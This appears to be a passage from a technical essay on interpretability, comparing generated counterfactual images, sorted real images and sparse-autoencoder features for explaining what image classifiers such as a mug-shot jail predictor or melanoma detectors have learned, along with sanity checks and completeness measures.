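If an explanation describes what a predictor has learned, it should change when the predictor has learned something else, or nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to check this for saliency maps and similar methods. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. Passing these checks does not prove that an explanation is useful, and failing them is not conclusive either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that one method failed when researchers ignored the signs of its values and passed when they kept them.

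Morphs need this kind of check because the generator shapes them even when the predictor has learned nothing. Steps in latent space exaggerate whatever the generator changes fastest. If the generator changed grooming fastest, morphs made with a predictor that had small, random sensitivities would usually change grooming most. One could test this by training a network on shuffled jailing decisions, making morphs with it and seeing whether strangers still mention scruffiness when they describe the morphs.

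Rahman and colleagues ran a check of this kind on melanoma classifiers. They turned up each of the seven controls and recorded how much the classifier's score rose. Before the first run, they set a rule that a network trained on shuffled labels must react less than a quarter as strongly as the real classifiers. It reacted about 2% as strongly, well within the limit. But its scores hardly varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real classifiers. When they divided each network's reactions by its own standard deviation, the figure rose to 47%, above the limit.

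They then trained 17 more such networks and found that these, too, produced statistically significant reactions and apparent favourites among the signs. A significant effect is therefore weak evidence by itself, and a real classifier's reaction should be compared with that of a network that has learned nothing. The real classifiers reacted more strongly to pigmentation. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score of all 15 classifiers trained on one collection of images, by an average of 3.12 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by about 23. It also raised the score of all six classifiers trained on another collection. Adjusted for the spread of the scores, the reaction was about four times that of the shuffled networks.

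They also trained classifiers to detect a single sign, so they knew what the audit should find. They first trained a detector of the blue-whitish veil by comparing the quarter of images with the highest veil labels to the quarter with the lowest. Hardly any of the images have a veil, so the two groups differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil. In the audit, the "veil detector" reacted mainly to vessels and pigmentation. This counted as a failure of the audit, though it was probably a correct description of the classifier.

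With carefully matched pairs of images, the audit identified the right sign for all 16 detectors. A rival method, which looks for concepts as directions in the network's internal activations, identified it for 11. The same network supplied the labels for these detectors and for the generator, so a shared error could have helped the audit. With labels from a second network, the audit was right for all 12 detectors of three signs, but there were too few suitable pairs to test the fourth.

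The audit reverses the order of steps in a morph. Rahman and colleagues change the image without consulting the classifier and only then look at its score, so the search can't exploit that classifier's weaknesses. However, they have to name every control in advance.

### Checking the name on real photographs

The grooming ratings of real mug shots and the slurring measurements on real ECGs don't use the generator, so they can show when people named a feature only because the generator tends to change it. An adversarial change would also fail this check, because the raters could not see it.

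This check works less well when features are correlated. If age and beards are correlated in real life, ratings of age will correlate with the score of a predictor that uses only beards. Controlling for beards solves the problem, but only if researchers think to do it. When a formula can change the feature, as with the colour of a skin image, researchers can alter real photographs and see whether the score changes.

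Dell and Rambachan argue that it doesn't matter how a procedure produced its hypotheses if it never uses the data that researchers keep for the final test. This would make most of the objections harmless for some purposes. A misleading morph can waste time by suggesting a feature that fails the test, and it can miss a better one, but it can't make a false hypothesis about judges true. They also suggest evaluating the whole procedure by how often it would return a feature that passes the final test if images and outcomes were unrelated.

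This seems right for Ludwig and Mullainathan, who want to learn about judges, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know whether its classifier relies on the make of the scanner. The hospital's question is about the predictor itself, and if the classifier does rely on the scanner's make but the counterfactuals don't show it, they will falsely reassure the hospital.

### Do people learn more from generated images?

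Even a faithful counterfactual has to be better than looking at real images and their scores. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, for which they created pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. The animals differ in the position of their legs, but the ranges overlap slightly. In the training images, colour helped to distinguish the animals when leg position was ambiguous, and block shape was correlated with leg position. The background and the animals' posture carried no information about which animal was shown.

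Since a program drew the animals, Sixt and colleagues could change one property without altering the rest. Changing the legs reversed the network's decision in 41.7% of images, colour in 7.1%, shape in 3.9% and the background in 2.6%. The background had this effect about two-thirds as often as shape did, but it shifted the score in no consistent direction. The change in shape accounted for 31% of the variation in the resulting score changes, and the change in background for less than 1%. Whether the network "uses" the background therefore depends on the measure chosen, though the study counted it as irrelevant.

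The study randomly assigned 240 people to one of three types of explanation, and 192 gave usable answers. One group saw counterfactuals. The baseline group saw 50 images in five columns, sorted by the network's score. The third group saw concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network, illustrated by highlighted regions. Everyone then said which of five properties were relevant.

| | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Concepts |
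|---|---|---|---|
| All properties | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| Legs | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not statistically significant. With only 62 and 71 people in the two groups, the study could have missed a modest advantage. Counterfactuals did help people find the legs and the colour, although the researchers had not planned the comparisons for single properties.

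The counterfactuals did worse on the background because it changed slightly along with everything else. Twelve people noticed the change and took it to mean that the background was relevant. Measurements with an independent network confirmed that the background had shifted, but only by about 0.05, compared with 0.66 for the legs. The conditions were unusually good because the network was invertible. The same network made both the predictions and the images, so the shift could not have come from a separate generator.

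Many other tests of counterfactuals are less demanding. Participants who recognised StylEx's features showed that they could see the changes, but not that they could work out what a classifier relies on. Researchers mostly evaluate newer methods with automatic measures. Bender and colleagues list as future work a blinded study in which human judges assess unselected images from every method.

Counterfactuals may work better for faces than they did for the animals. The animals vary in only a few ways, which people can check one by one in a grid of 50 pictures, while any two groups of real faces differ in many ways. A fair test would show one group of people the jail predictor's morphs and another group real mug shots with high and low scores, matched on age, sex and race, and compare the features each group names.

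### Other routes from a predictor to a name

Dell and Rambachan divide procedures like the mug-shot study into four stages:

1. Score each image, text or recording. The score can be the outcome itself, a predictor's output or a position in an embedding.
2. Contrast examples with high and low scores.
3. Interpret the contrast by having someone name the difference.
4. Evaluate the named feature on fresh data.

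The second stage can also use real cases from the two ends of the score instead of morphs. In a study of child protection that Dell and Rambachan describe, the researchers grouped cases whose administrative records indicated similar risk. Within each group, they compared the case notes that a predictor scored highest with those it scored lowest, and a language model named five themes in the differences. The animal study also sorted real images by score, but without grouping them first, and people learned about as much from the sorted images as from counterfactuals.

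The third kind of contrast uses a sparse autoencoder. To separate the concepts that a single direction mixes, the autoencoder rewrites an embedding e as a much longer list,

z = ReLU(We + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training requires that nearly all the entries of z are zero for any one image and that a linear formula can still recover e from the rest. Ideally, each entry then responds to a single concept. One picks the entries that predict the outcome and compares real examples in which an entry is high with examples in which it is zero.

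Bender and colleagues use this approach on photographs, with a public sparse autoencoder that has 6,144 entries. They first approximate the classifier with a linear formula that uses only a few entries. For each one, they raise or lower its value in a photograph's embedding, within the range found in real images, and have a generator draw the result. They credit an entry only if the real classifier's decision changes and encoding the new picture shows that the entry moved in the intended direction.

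One test used training photographs of fireboats and lifeboats, filtered so that a classifier would rely on jets of water. The entry for water jets came first, as expected. The linear formula had predicted 444 changed decisions for it, of which 92 passed the checks. The entry with the second-most predicted changes had 309, of which only four passed. Ranking entries without drawing the pictures would have put this second entry near the top.

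They also looked at a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, with no planted shortcut. The entry that responded most strongly across these photographs represented trains in general, which doesn't help distinguish the two kinds. Using their ranking, they found railway tracks and graffiti instead. An earlier study had reported graffiti, but the tracks were new. Retraining the classifier to ignore them raised its average accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%.

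The weak point was the entries' names, which an automatic method had assigned by matching the entries to words. They included "hertfordshire", "bin" and "travelling". The before-and-after pictures showed that "bin" stood for a change in the body of the car. "Tracks" meant a central view down a receding line, and the classifier would call an empty track a freight car. But many of these edits rearranged the whole scene, so they were far from minimal.

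Language models can do better than word matching, but they also lose information. Dell and Rambachan reanalysed 2,951 people's written explanations of inflation and kept the 20 sparse-autoencoder entries that best predicted the inflation each person expected. The entries recovered 77% of the predictive signal in an earlier study's hand-coded categories. When the analysis instead used a language model's names for the 20 concepts, 51% remained. They say researchers could in principle choose between people and language models for images too.

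### How much do the names explain?

Dell and Rambachan measure the completeness of a set of named features H with the formula

C(H) = (perf(H) − perf(naive)) / (perf(B) − perf(naive)).

Here perf measures predictive performance, B is a flexible predictor used as the benchmark, and the naive model is the starting point. Completeness is 0 if the named features do no better than the naive model and 1 if they do as well as the benchmark. In the child-protection study, the five themes had a completeness of about 84%.

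The gap between this figure and the 27% for the mug shots doesn't show that the case notes were much better understood, because the two measure different things. The 84% measures success by AUC in predicting a real decision, starting from 0.5 for guessing. The 27% is the share of variation in the jail predictor's own scores, including any noise in them. The 51% for inflation starts from a model that already includes each person's demographic and other recorded characteristics, and its benchmark is a set of hand-coded categories.

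The mug-shot figures show how much these choices matter. For judges' decisions, with the named features and the predictor together as the benchmark, completeness is 2.18/3.87, or 56%, instead of 27%. If we go back to the predictor's scores but count only what the features add to the defendant's sex, it is

(27.3 − 19.5) / (100 − 19.5) = 9.7%.

A weak benchmark also makes completeness look high, since there is less to explain. Any feature that predicts well raises completeness, even if it is only correlated with what the predictor uses.

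### What the failure of eigenfaces supports

In this framework, eigenface coordinates are a simple embedding. Ludwig and Mullainathan seem to have judged them by how the components look, which skips the contrasting stage. They could have picked the coordinate most closely related to the predictor's score and shown people real mug shots from its two ends, so that nobody had to interpret a ghostly face. That would have been a fairer test, though it might still have failed, because a change in the hairline alone can be spread over many components.

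A better representation helps even when the analysis stays linear. Bender and colleagues compared two sets of directions for editing their artificial pictures of squares. They got one set from labels for the true features, and the other by applying a calculation closely related to the one behind eigenfaces to a network's internal representation of the pictures instead of their pixels. When used to repair a biased classifier, counterfactuals along the labelled directions achieved a gain of 79.2%, and those along the unlabelled directions achieved 78.2%. The close match is less impressive because they had trained that network on the true features, and they did not repeat the comparison on faces. But the result agrees with the success of linear models fitted to StyleGAN2's codes.

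The failure of eigenfaces is therefore an argument for a richer representation, and for using the predictor's score to decide which parts of it matter, but not for generated images in particular. Researchers can compare real faces from the two ends of a score, or from a sparse autoencoder's entries, without a generator. The reason to use a generator is that, unlike these methods, it can change one face while keeping most of it the same, and researchers can then run the predictor on the result. In the fireboat test, doing this ruled out a false lead. It is not yet known whether it also helps people name features in faces.
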